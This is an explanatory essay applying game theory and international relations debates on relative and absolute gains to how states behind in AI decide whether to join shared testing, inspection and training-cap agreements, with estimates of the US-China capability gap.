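# How States Behind in AI Decide Whether to Join Shared Testing and Safety Agreements

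## What shared testing and safety agreements ask of a state that is behind

In international agreements on AI safety, governments promise one another to test the most capable AI systems, share the results, admit inspectors, or refrain from training larger systems. The United States leads in building these systems, China follows some months behind, and most other states have no developer near the frontier. Nearly every government that considers an agreement therefore represents a *lagging state*, one whose developers have less capable AI than the leading state's, or that has no frontier developers at all.

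A lagging state has four options. It can join and comply. It can join and then break the terms, openly or in secret, which scholars of treaties call *defection*. It can stay out for good. Or it can wait outside and benefit from the safety created by other states' restraint without restraining itself, which economists call *free riding*. How attractive each option looks depends a great deal on what the agreement requires of its members.

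### What members have to do

Agreements differ widely in what they demand. The table runs roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Agreement | What a member does | What a lagging state gives up | What it may get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Endorses principles in public | Very little | A voice when drafting of firmer rules begins |
| Exchange of test results | Sends other members its findings about models | Secrecy about its own models and its testers' skill | Warnings of dangerous capabilities, testing methods |
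| Access to models | Lets other members examine its developers' models, sometimes before release | Control over who sees unreleased systems, if it has any | Knowledge of what the leader's systems can do |
| Inspection | Admits outsiders to data centres and laboratories | Secrecy about hardware, methods and military projects | Evidence that the leader is keeping its word |
| Limit on training | Keeps training runs below a ceiling | Some freedom to catch up | Less shared risk, and a leader that also slows down |

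A state without frontier developers can accept most of these requirements easily. It has no unreleased models to show and no large training runs to cut, so the burdens of disclosure and restraint fall mainly on states such as China. It would still have to pay for the specialists and computing power that a national testing institute needs. Signing a declaration commits any state to little, so a signature on one from 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence of what a government would accept in a binding treaty.

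*Shared testing*, which covers the next two rows of the table, means that states examine frontier models together or give each other access to models or test results. In July 2026 two government test centres, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published the findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Any government, including China's, could read these findings without joining an agreement. Joining adds access to the information that members share only with each other.

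China has another reason to hesitate over an exchange. A Chinese laboratory that shared a list of its model's weaknesses would be giving it to CAISI, which has the official task of assessing "adversary AI systems" and which the US government regards as one means of advancing American leadership in AI. The leader also has reason to worry, because sharing its safety methods may help followers catch up. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also advance capabilities, or need advanced capabilities to work at all. Followers should therefore expect the leader to hold back some of the most useful material.

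A government that can examine the leader's closed models on release has several months to repair its own networks before models with similar cyber skills become available for download. In mid-2026 UK AISI compared the cyber skills of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the maker's service, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, trailed by four to seven months.

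Inspection is a form of *verification*, which is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recalls that states accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, despite some loss of sovereignty, because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A lagging state that doubts the danger from AI will find the same intrusion harder to justify. But inspection is also one of the few ways it can learn what goes on inside an American data centre.

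Whether a limit on training freezes a state in an inferior position depends largely on where the ceiling is set. Finke considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4 in 2025 and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, though it warns that both estimates are speculative. If they are right, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would have ruled out xAI's run and left Alibaba room to grow more than sixfold, so such a cap would constrain the leader first. A much lower ceiling, or one combined with controls on who may buy chips, could hold the follower where it is.

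A state that is behind can also gain by staying out of a cap. Finke describes a non-signatory that has been far behind and buys enough chips for a training run at the cap, which puts it on roughly equal footing with the leading signatories. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With that clause, an outsider can still catch up, but it can't count on the leaders staying at the cap while it overtakes them.

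### How large the gap is

Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, and thinks that states' incentives when entering an agreement may depend sensitively on this *capability gap*, the distance between the leader's best systems and a lagging state's. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. Chinese models have trailed American ones on that index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI published this long-run average before most of the models of 2026 existed.

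The newest measurement dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each leading open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka compares types of model, not countries, so Chinese models with private weights do not count. Unreleased models do not count either, and Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier.

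Other measurements give longer lags. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks, two of them withheld from developers to prevent training on the answers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The estimates differ partly because the tests differ. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, presumably because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

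Gaps in per cent look far smaller and are harder to interpret. In October 2026, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, in Mint, reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. Stanford University's AI Index had already declared the gap "effectively closed", based on an American lead of 2.7% in March, according to *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, in Business Today. Yet in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, gave scores from another index of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese model, which is 28% lower. The size of the gap depends on how hard the questions are. If a test is easy enough for every strong model to do well, months of progress add only a couple of points.

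The follower's position also changes quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). In June, the founder of Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, predicted that China would match Anthropic's top model, then Claude Fable 5, within the year (Shen, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, 2026). Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5 in November, about five months after Fable 5's release. By December, though, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so Fable 5 was no longer its top model.

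A reasonable estimate of the gap between public models at the end of 2026 is three to eight months, with six or seven months a better guess for cyber skills. The gap may widen, and Tom's Hardware expects it to reach up to nine months, because the US government has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made it harder to train a model on a stronger model's output, which is called *distillation*.

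It is unclear how large a lead would make the United States willing to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the unstated answer is "the larger, the better". If that is right, a lagging state can't assume that its weakness will make the leader willing to negotiate.

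### Close and distant followers

China is a *close follower*, a lagging state near enough to the leader to hope to overtake it. Stanford counted 30 major models from China in 2025 and 50 from the United States. An agreement could deny China a lead that it believes it might win, so it will closely examine any clause on chips, training runs or secrecy.

Most signatories of AI declarations are *distant followers*, with no realistic prospect of leading. They want protection from systems that others build, access to the useful ones, and some say in the rules. A country with its own AI developer may still belong to this group. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147, and Alibaba's best model of that spring scored about 139. No agreed number of months separates close followers from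 distant ones, and the classification depends as much on a government's own hopes as on benchmarks.

The same treaty can therefore require a sacrifice from one lagging state and almost nothing from another. A training cap that the Chinese government would study for months might never affect a developer in a country whose largest run is a hundredth of the cap. That country has little bargaining power because its promise to stay below the cap matters little to anyone.

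### Promises without an enforcer

States make all these choices under what international relations scholars call *anarchy*, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. If a government secretly trained a model above an agreed ceiling, no world police force could enter the data centre and switch it off. Some proposals would give members keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any one of them could halt the rest. Finke assumes the harder case, in which nobody has such a key and the main reason to comply is that a violation damages a state's reputation.

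When no higher authority can enforce agreements, two states can end up with an outcome that both dislike. The standard illustration is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two states each decide whether to respect a training cap. If both respect it, each gets 3 points. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, the cheat gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore scores higher by breaking the cap, whether the other respects it (4 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). So both break it and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. If inspectors always catch a cheat and the penalty is 2 points, cheating on a partner who complies yields 2 instead of 4, and respecting the cap becomes the better choice for both. However, the example treats the two states as equals, which a lagging state and a leader are not.

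States can also benefit from safety that they did not help produce. A *public good* is something that nobody can be excluded from and where one user's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate as an example. They contrast it with a club good, such as a satellite network, which members can share without using it up but can keep outsiders from using. Shared testing produces both public goods, such as a published warning about a dangerous model, and club goods, such as early access to the model. The more of an agreement's value comes from club goods, the stronger a lagging state's reason to join.

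States can free ride on published test findings. A small country that runs no testing institute can still read the British and American findings on Kimi K3 and use them to protect its networks. Blomquist and colleagues warn that if many states do this, total spending on safety will fall below what all of them would want. They also note that a great power may find safety worth paying for even if nobody else contributes, in which case the free riders lose little.

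A state far behind the leaders can stay out of an agreement and still benefit from their restraint, since its absence hardly changes what they do. China can't rely on this because, by Amodei's reasoning, the United States would probably refuse to slow down if China stayed out of a training limit.

Under what economists call the *participation constraint*, a state joins an agreement only if membership leaves it at least as well off, by its own measure, as staying out. Suppose a small state values the safety from an agreement at 10 points and would lose 3 points in money and secrecy by joining. If the other states will go ahead without it, and it would still get 8 points of safety from outside, then joining yields 7 points and staying out yields 8, so it stays out. It would join if the alternative were no agreement at all. If the members then offer *benefit sharing* (technology, computing power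 or income in return for joining) worth 2 points, joining yields 9 and the state signs.

These calculations include only what the state itself receives. A government that also cares how much its rival receives may turn down an agreement that would leave its own state better off.

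## Relative and absolute gains

An *absolute gain* is what a state gets from an agreement, compared with having no agreement. A *relative gain* is what it gets compared with what another state gets. In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over which decides whether states cooperate. Neoliberal institutionalists thought that states mostly pursue absolute gains and that treaties and international organisations help them do so. Realists replied that a state has to watch how much its partners gain, because no world government will protect it from them later. The dispute matters for AI because an agreement could easily benefit every member but benefit the leader most.

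### Cooperation through repetition

The institutionalist case owes most to two 1984 books, Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* and Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony*. Axelrod and Keohane both accept that nobody can enforce promises between states. To show that the realists' "pessimism about welfare-increasing cooperation is exaggerated", Keohane even borrows their assumptions about what states want. His main critic, Grieco (1988), quotes this line in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*.

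In a single prisoner's dilemma over a training cap, each state does better by breaking the cap. But states meet again, and if the same two face this choice year after year, each can punish the other for cheating. Under *tit-for-tat*, a state cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. A state leaves its rival's satellites alone because the rival could shoot down that state's satellites in return.

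Suppose the two states in the earlier example receive the same payoffs every year, and a state that catches the other cheating abandons the cap for good. A state that cheats then gains one extra point this year (4 instead of 3) and loses two points in every later year (1 instead of 3). Cheating doesn't pay if the state values a point next year at least a third as much as a point this year.

Political scientists call the weight that states give to later payoffs the *shadow of the future*. Whether a state respects the cap depends on this weight and on how long a violation would go unnoticed. A state that values next year's points at 70% of this year's will respect the cap if the other side would discover cheating within three years, but not if discovery would take four.

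Keohane thought international institutions help on both counts. They bring the same states together regularly, supply information about what each is doing, and define violations. They also link issues, so that a state caught training a model above the cap might lose access to other members' test results.

Fearon derives a general condition that must hold for every member if an agreement is to last:

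rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ is the time others need to detect and answer a violation, a is the payoff from cheating, c is the state's loss from having no agreement, and z is its share of the benefits. A smaller z makes the right-hand side smaller and the condition harder to meet. The member with the worst terms is therefore the most tempted to cheat, unless it would lose a great deal if the agreement collapsed. A leader that pushes a follower into a lopsided deal may have to pay for closer inspection to keep the follower compliant.

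In all these calculations, each state counts only its own points. Arthur Stein, another institutionalist, conceded that this is "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest". Grieco based his objection on that concession.

### Grieco's objection

Grieco argues that a state's first aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their position at its expense, since a partner may later attack it. A state may therefore refuse, leave or limit its part in an agreement if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own absolute gains would be large. Better inspection doesn't remove this worry. Inspectors can establish that the leader is complying, but the leader may still gain more than anyone else when every state complies.

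Grieco expressed the idea as a formula for how much a state values an agreement:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain, as institutionalists assume. The larger k is, the worse off the state considers itself for each point by which its partner's gain exceeds its own.

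Suppose an AI agreement gives a lagging state 3 points and the leader 5, and having no agreement is worth 0. If k is the weight the lagging state gives to the 2-point gap, the agreement is worth 3 − 2k to it. If k is 1, the agreement is worth 1 point and the state joins. If k is 2, it is worth −1 and the state refuses, even though it would gain 3 points by joining. The threshold is a k of 1.5, which is the state's own gain divided by the gap. If the leader gained 9 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and even a government that gave the gap fairly little weight would refuse.

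Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco's formula is less strict than his prose, in which states refuse whenever a partner gains more. Under the formula, if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to the state. It therefore joins, even though the gap of 35 is larger than its own gain. Outsiders can't readily observe a government's k, so the formula can't forecast what China will do. It is more useful for working out which changes to a deal would matter.

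Lieshout's more serious complaint is that Grieco neglects what happens without an agreement. A state may hate that an ally gains far more from an alliance than it does, and still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. A follower that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously is in a similar position.

There may also be a gap without an agreement. Suppose that without one the follower gains nothing and the leader still gains 2 by racing ahead. The gap is then 2 points whether or not the follower joins. Staying out is worth −2k to the follower and joining is worth 3 − 2k, so it should join however much it dislikes the leader's advantage.

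If the follower instead expects to win the race, gaining 2 points without an agreement while the leader gains none, staying out is worth 2 + 2k, and the follower joins only if k is below 0.25. A government as confident as Zhipu's founder has good reason to reject a cap that it would welcome if it expected to fall further behind. A close follower's decision may depend as much on how it expects the race to go as on how much it fears the leader.

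### What makes the gap matter more or less

Grieco expected states to worry less about unequal gains when the partner is an ally than when it is an antagonist, though he thought some of this worry would remain even between allies. Britain can test a Chinese model jointly with the United States without worrying much about which of them learns more. China would have far more reason to worry about what CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, learned from an exchange.

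Grieco also disagreed with institutionalists about industrial agreements that bring military benefits. Institutionalists would expect the added benefits to attract states, while Grieco expected states to fear that a partner could gain more and use it against them. Much of what states could share about AI has the same dual use. For example, a test of how well a model breaks into company networks shows defenders what to repair and attackers what is possible.

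It then matters whether such knowledge favours attackers or defenders. Jervis (1978) argued that states cooperate more easily when being exploited does them little harm, when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The last condition is hard to meet with AI. The same model can find flaws in a government's own software and in its rival's, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a programme is defensive or offensive. An agreement limited to repairing shared software, or to preventing models from escaping their developers' control, should raise k less than one that covers methods for making models more capable.

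Lieshout argues that a large difference in strength can also lower k, a state's sensitivity to unequal gains. This would help explain why a distant follower is willing to join. Such a state could not stand up to the United States alone before AI, and a somewhat longer American lead changes that very little. It may well watch a neighbour of its own size more closely than the leader. Duncan Snidal argued that concern about unequal gains also weakens as more states take part.

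### Where the concern comes from

Grieco treats concern for relative gains as part of what states want, while Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes it to the constraints they face. The states in his model try to increase their own gains, but must consider that a partner may turn an advantage into military force. If force is effective and can be used without heavy losses, they avoid unequal deals, as realists expect. If the losses would be too great for force to be used, they accept any deal that benefits them, as institutionalists expect.

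Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares states with firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a hundred competitors or none. They attribute the different prices that monopolists and competitive firms charge to differences in their markets, not in their goals.

In the earlier agreement, the lagging state gains 3 points and the leader gains 5. If the leader could later use its advantage to force concessions worth 4 points, but would lose 6 points by doing so, it would have no reason to try. The lagging state would keep its 3 points, so it would join. If new weapons reduced the leader's loss to 1 point, the leader would force the concessions. The lagging state would then end up with −1, so it would refuse the agreement. The lagging state never cares about the leader's gains for their own sake, but an observer using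 Grieco's formula would conclude that its k had jumped from 0 to 2.

Powell treats Grieco's k as something to explain, which makes much of the argument between realists and institutionalists an empirical question. Keohane and Lisa Martin claimed in 1995 that institutionalism, by working out when institutions can help, also shows when realists are right. Miller finds this unsatisfying because both schools are vague about how a gain today becomes a danger later, which is also the question in dispute over AI.

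People who think an AI lead could be decisive expect AI systems to take over most AI research. A lead of a few months might then grow until the follower could no longer close it, and the leader might find ways to disable the follower's networks or weapons with little loss to itself. Repeated punishment would not protect the follower from this. Miller observes that a prisoner's dilemma changes when one player can eliminate the other, since there may be no next round.

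Those who doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive expect followers to stay only months behind, as China has since 2023. A half-year advantage is hard to turn into conquest, particularly against a country with nuclear weapons. China's record is good evidence of how quickly followers have imitated leaders so far, but weaker evidence about the future, because human researchers rather than AI systems did most of the work in that period.

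A government that believes a lead in AI could be decisive may refuse any agreement that leaves the leader ahead, or it may badly want an agreement because the leader would otherwise get the decisive system first. Its choice depends on whether the terms would make the leader's advantage larger or smaller than it would be without an agreement. With a training cap, that depends on how high the cap is set and on any chip controls that come with it.

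The leader can't safely offer unlimited restraint either. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can save money by arming less, but only down to the level at which one of them would prefer to attack, a limit Fearon calls the "war constraint". If AI becomes central to military strength, a cap on it could run into the same limit, and neither government would accept a cap so low that it invited an attack.

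### Changing the terms

If an unequal gain is the obstacle, the leader could give the follower part of its share. For the follower with a k of 2, the original deal was worth −1. A transfer of 0.2 points from the leader raises the follower's gain to 3.2 and lowers the leader's to 4.8, which brings the deal's value to the follower up to zero. Such a small transfer is enough because it both adds to the follower's gain and narrows the gap. If the two states split their 8 points evenly, the gap disappears and k no longer affects the deal's value. Benefit sharing in AI agreements rests partly on this reasoning.

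Fearon concludes that a relative-gains problem can block a profitable agreement only if two conditions hold. The states must be unable to promise credibly that they won't exploit a future advantage, and they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance of power. He complains that those who stress relative gains haven't explained when the second condition holds. Grieco answered that states sometimes accept unequal gains, and that it is "implausible" to expect them to bargain the problem away routinely. This is a fair description of how states behave, but it doesn't explain why the bargaining should fail.

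One reason to expect bargaining over AI to fail is that some gains are hard to divide. Two rivals can split the income from a powerful model, but only one can have it first. Another reason is that a follower might want to be paid in advanced chips, which the leader would hesitate to supply because they could help the follower overtake it. Money is less sensitive, though a government can spend it on chips or weapons.

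Payments spread over many years depend on the leader's continued goodwill. Suppose the United States promised China a yearly share of its AI income in return for a limit on Chinese training runs. If the limit let the American lead grow, China might be too weak to retaliate when the payments stopped. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat fails in this situation, because the agreement itself changes each side's later ability to punish the other. Payment in advance, or a limit that lapses as soon as a payment is late, would protect the follower better.

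Uncertainty can also cause side payments to fail. Nobody can say with confidence what the models of 2028 will be able to do, or which country would gain most from a limit on them. Fearon acknowledges that very cautious states might then prefer no agreement to any possible division of the expected gains. Reviewing the terms frequently would reduce the risk but give members more occasions to quarrel about them.

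### Holding out for better terms

Even states that don't fear one another can fail to agree on how to share a benefit. Fearon thinks both schools neglected this. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and an AI treaty could take many forms. The members would have to decide where to set the cap, who inspects whom, and who pays for the inspectors.

In Fearon's model two states choose between two deals. Each prefers either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, so both wait for the other to give in. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*. If the states don't settle at once, the average delay is

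t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are what the first state would get each year from its preferred deal and from the other one, c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal, and r is again the rate at which they discount the future.

Suppose that each of two states gets 1 point a year from its preferred deal and 0 from the other deal, and that each loses 5 points a year without an agreement. If both discount the future by 10% a year, they take one year to settle on average. If they care more about the future and discount it by only 5%, they take two years. If they discount it by 10% but lose only 1 point a year without an agreement, they take five years.

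A long future therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce, as Axelrod and Keohane said, but it also makes a better deal more worth waiting for. A treaty meant to fix each country's computing power for decades would give a close follower a strong reason to hold out, while an agreement to test next year's models together would give it much less reason. A short notice period for withdrawal, such as Finke recommends, should also make signing easier because no country would be stuck with bad terms for long, but it would make the restraint less dependable.

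The state that suffers less without an agreement can wait longer and usually gets its way. Each government knows better than the other how much it would suffer, so it may hold out to show that it can. A follower that doubts that AI is dangerous has a bargaining advantage over a leader that is alarmed by it. A leader that expects to pull further ahead can also wait. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely. He called America's greater military potential "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the costs of the arms race until the Soviet Union gave way. Qian's finding that Washington wants as large an AI lead as possible suggests that some American officials may reason similarly today.

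Waiting is risky for some followers because, in talks among many states, the others may go ahead without the one that holds out. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the negotiations over the Single European Act by raising the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. A follower far behind the leader is easy to leave out of an AI agreement, so it has little to gain from delay. China can wait with less risk because it is much harder to leave out of a training cap.

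The model's weak point is that it allows only two deals. Standard bargaining theory predicts that states would settle immediately if they could propose any compromise and knew each other's limits. If they are unsure of those limits, long delays become possible again, but the theory no longer gives a single prediction. The model is therefore better at explaining why states may refuse a deal that would benefit them than at predicting how long they will refuse it.

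### Telling the explanations apart

A lagging state that refuses to join an AI agreement may fear that the leader would gain more, want better terms, or expect the leader to cheat. These motives are hard to tell apart from the refusal alone, but a government would probably react differently to changing circumstances depending on which one it had.

| | Fear of relative gains | Hard bargaining | Fear of cheating |
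|---|---|---|---|
| What officials say in private | The leader will use its larger gain to threaten us | We can get more if we wait | The leader will break the terms in secret |
| Reaction to stronger inspection | Still refuses | Still holds out, perhaps for longer | Becomes willing to join |
| Reaction to a better offer | Joins if the offer removes the dangerous advantage | Signs, or asks for a little more | Still refuses |
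| Reaction to a firm deadline | Little change | Gives way near the end | Little change |
| Partners it accepts | Allies before rivals | Anyone who offers good terms | Anyone it can monitor |

The Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations is a clear case of hard bargaining. Governments ignored the deadlines that the negotiators set for themselves, then made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired. States that feared one another's growing power would have had no reason to concede because that authority was about to expire.

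Fearon counts a government as concerned with relative gains only if its leaders feared that a particular disadvantage would later expose them to military danger or economic extortion. Bargaining hard for an advantage or worrying about domestic industries isn't enough. He finds little evidence of such fears in Grieco's own study of trade barriers between the United States and the European Community. By the same standard, a Chinese government that rejected a training cap to protect Alibaba's future earnings would be pursuing an absolute gain. It would be concerned with relative gains if it rejected the cap because the United States might use a longer lead to dictate terms over Taiwan.

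Official explanations are a poor guide to why governments oppose agreements. The American military objected to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) with the Soviet Union because, it said, nobody could monitor it properly. Fearon thinks these objections were often a respectable cover for disliking the terms. A government that complains that an AI treaty can't be verified may be doing the same. Negotiators could find out by offering the inspections it asks for and seeing whether it raises a new objection.

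The record of negotiations can also mislead, because states that expect everyone to cheat seldom bargain seriously. They avoid talks, discuss only how monitoring might work, or sign something vague. A researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore see a lot of haggling over terms and may underestimate the fear of cheating. To avoid this, Fearon looks at American and Soviet arms control over two decades. Before reconnaissance satellites, doubts about monitoring helped prevent serious talks. Once each side could count the other's missiles from space, the main obstacle to SALT I was disagreement over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

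## How the number of participants changes the decision

The argument so far has mostly concerned two states, a leader and a follower, but an AI agreement could have a hundred members. A government deciding whether to join would have to consider how many states sign, how many rivals it compares itself with, and how many developers can build frontier systems.

These numbers can differ widely. A treaty between the United States and China would have only two members, but the United States would have to restrain OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and China would have to restrain Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. If a hundred countries far behind in AI also signed, the number of frontier developers would not change, and China would probably still compare itself mainly with the United States. A third country that caught up with the leaders would add a rival and a developer, even if it signed nothing.

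### How many rivals a state watches

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepted that concern for relative gains makes cooperation between two states harder. He found that this concern matters much less when there are more than two competitors, though it may still influence the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate.

Suppose a follower cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of the other states. (In Grieco's formula, its k would be so large that its own gain would hardly count apart from that difference.) An agreement gives the follower 3 points and the leader 5.

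| Situation | Follower's gain | Gain it compares itself with | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader is the only other state | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Three outsiders also exist and gain nothing | 3 | 1.25 | +1.75 |
| Those three join and gain 4 each | 3 | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| They join, but the follower watches only the leader | 3 | 5 | −2 |

If a follower accepts an unequal deal while three other states stay out, it falls behind one rival but moves ahead of those three. If the three then join on better terms than the follower's, it falls behind them too. Having more states outside the deal therefore makes it more acceptable to the follower, but having more states join may not. Neither matters to a state that compares itself only with the leader.

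Joining can be the follower's better choice even when its value is negative, because the others may go ahead without it. If they did, and the leader still gained 5 and the other three 4 each, staying out would be worth −4.25 to the follower and joining −1.25. If the follower compared itself only with the leader, staying out would be worth −5 and joining −2. So even a government that cares only about its relative position may join an agreement that it would have vetoed if it could.

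This illustration is much simpler than Snidal's model. In the illustration, payoffs are fixed and the state ignores absolute gains, whereas Snidal starts from games in which states choose whether to cooperate. He found that concern for relative gains has much less effect when the starting game, based on absolute gains alone, isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose states exchange test results in pairs, and an honest exchange is worth 4 points to each side. If one state takes its partner's results and hides its own, it gets 2 points, because the joint work suffers, and its partner gets 0. Cheating an honest partner therefore leaves a state 2 points worse off than honesty would, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But when there are only two states, cheating also gives the cheat a 2-point lead, so a state with a k above 1 would cheat.

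Suppose three states all exchange results with one another. If one state cheats a partner, it loses 2 points and the other two lose an average of 2 points, so it gains no advantage over their average. With five states, the cheating state would fall behind the average, because three of its rivals are not involved and keep all their gains.

A state that secretly breaks a common training cap may move ahead of every other member at once, and its lead over the average rival is then as large with four rivals as with one. Having more members is therefore more reassuring for exchanges between pairs of states than for a limit that all of them share.

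### Objections to Snidal's result

Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the dispute in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), each defending his own position. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative gains diminishes as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco had objected to.

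A more general proof can't settle how many rivals a Chinese official should count. If two states are far ahead of all the others in AI, the relevant number may be two, however many other states exist. Snidal had allowed for this in 1991 by making an exception for a world with a few central states. That exception seems more relevant to AI in 2026 than the general rule, at least for China.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed two other assumptions. The first is that states compare the size of their gains, whereas Mosher thinks they compare percentages. Suppose a follower has a strength of 50 and the leader has 100, and an agreement gives the follower 3 points and the leader 5. The follower grows by 6% and the leader by 5%, so by this measure the leader has more reason to object.

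Mosher's second objection is that new states usually appear because an old one breaks up, so they are smaller than the state they replace. Suppose a state with a strength of 100 splits into five equal parts. A deal worth 5 points would have strengthened the old state by 5%, but it strengthens one of the new states by 25%. So although there are more rivals, a single deal can do more to upset the balance among them. Mosher concludes that concern for relative gains can keep blocking cooperation under many conditions, and derives predictions for breakups such as the Soviet Union's and for mergers such as the European Union.

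The point about percentages applies directly to AI, where a follower can gain fewer points than the leader and still catch up. The point about breakups applies less well, because a country becomes a new AI power by building up its own developers, not by splitting an existing power. A merger is easier to imagine. If European governments pooled their computing power and researchers, several distant followers might become one state-like rival that the leaders had to watch.

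### Free riding and cheating in larger groups

Even if fear of relative gains fades in a larger group, other problems grow. The first one Oye (1985) discusses in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* is the difficulty of finding out which interests the states share. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments managed this under great pressure. In 1914, it was much harder even to establish which governments mattered and what each wanted. A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, can't control its own agencies, or misreads the others' actions.

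Cheating becomes harder to trace as more states join. If one of two members finds signs that someone has secretly bought enough chips to break a training cap, it knows whom to suspect, but in a group of twenty it may have nineteen suspects.

Cheating also becomes harder to punish as more states join. Oye asks what would happen if twenty prisoners, rather than two, had to keep silent. If one confessed, the others could retaliate by confessing in the next round, but this would hurt everyone who had kept silent, and cooperation might collapse. A training cap has the same weakness, because if nineteen members abandon it to punish the twentieth, they also lose its protection against one another. Cheating on an exchange of test results is easier to punish, because the other members can stop sending results to the cheat and continue to exchange them among themselves.

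The threat of exclusion is more serious in small groups. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes this for AI laboratories. When only a few laboratories work at the frontier, they can see one another's violations and expect to need one another again, so none wants to be excluded from future deals. The paper cites research on New York's diamond dealers and on the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, who relied on similar threats.

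But each deal takes work even when there are few participants. Two laboratories still have to find data or computing power that each wants from the other, agree on who owns the results, draw up a contract without giving away secrets, and check that the other side is keeping to it. Governments would face much the same work. If they arranged everything in pairs, two states would need one deal, five would need ten, and twenty would need 190.

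Common rules and a common organisation can reduce this work. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO used a committee called CoCom to agree on a list of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union. The list made clear which exports counted as cheating, so members had no reason to quarrel over the rest. But Oye points out that states must first cooperate to create such a body.

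States can also start with fewer members, which usually makes agreement easier and more robust, but the benefits are smaller, and the states left out may try to undermine the arrangement. For some purposes, a small group is not enough. A single supplier outside an embargo can sell the target what it needs, and a single capable state outside a training cap can keep training models that exceed it.

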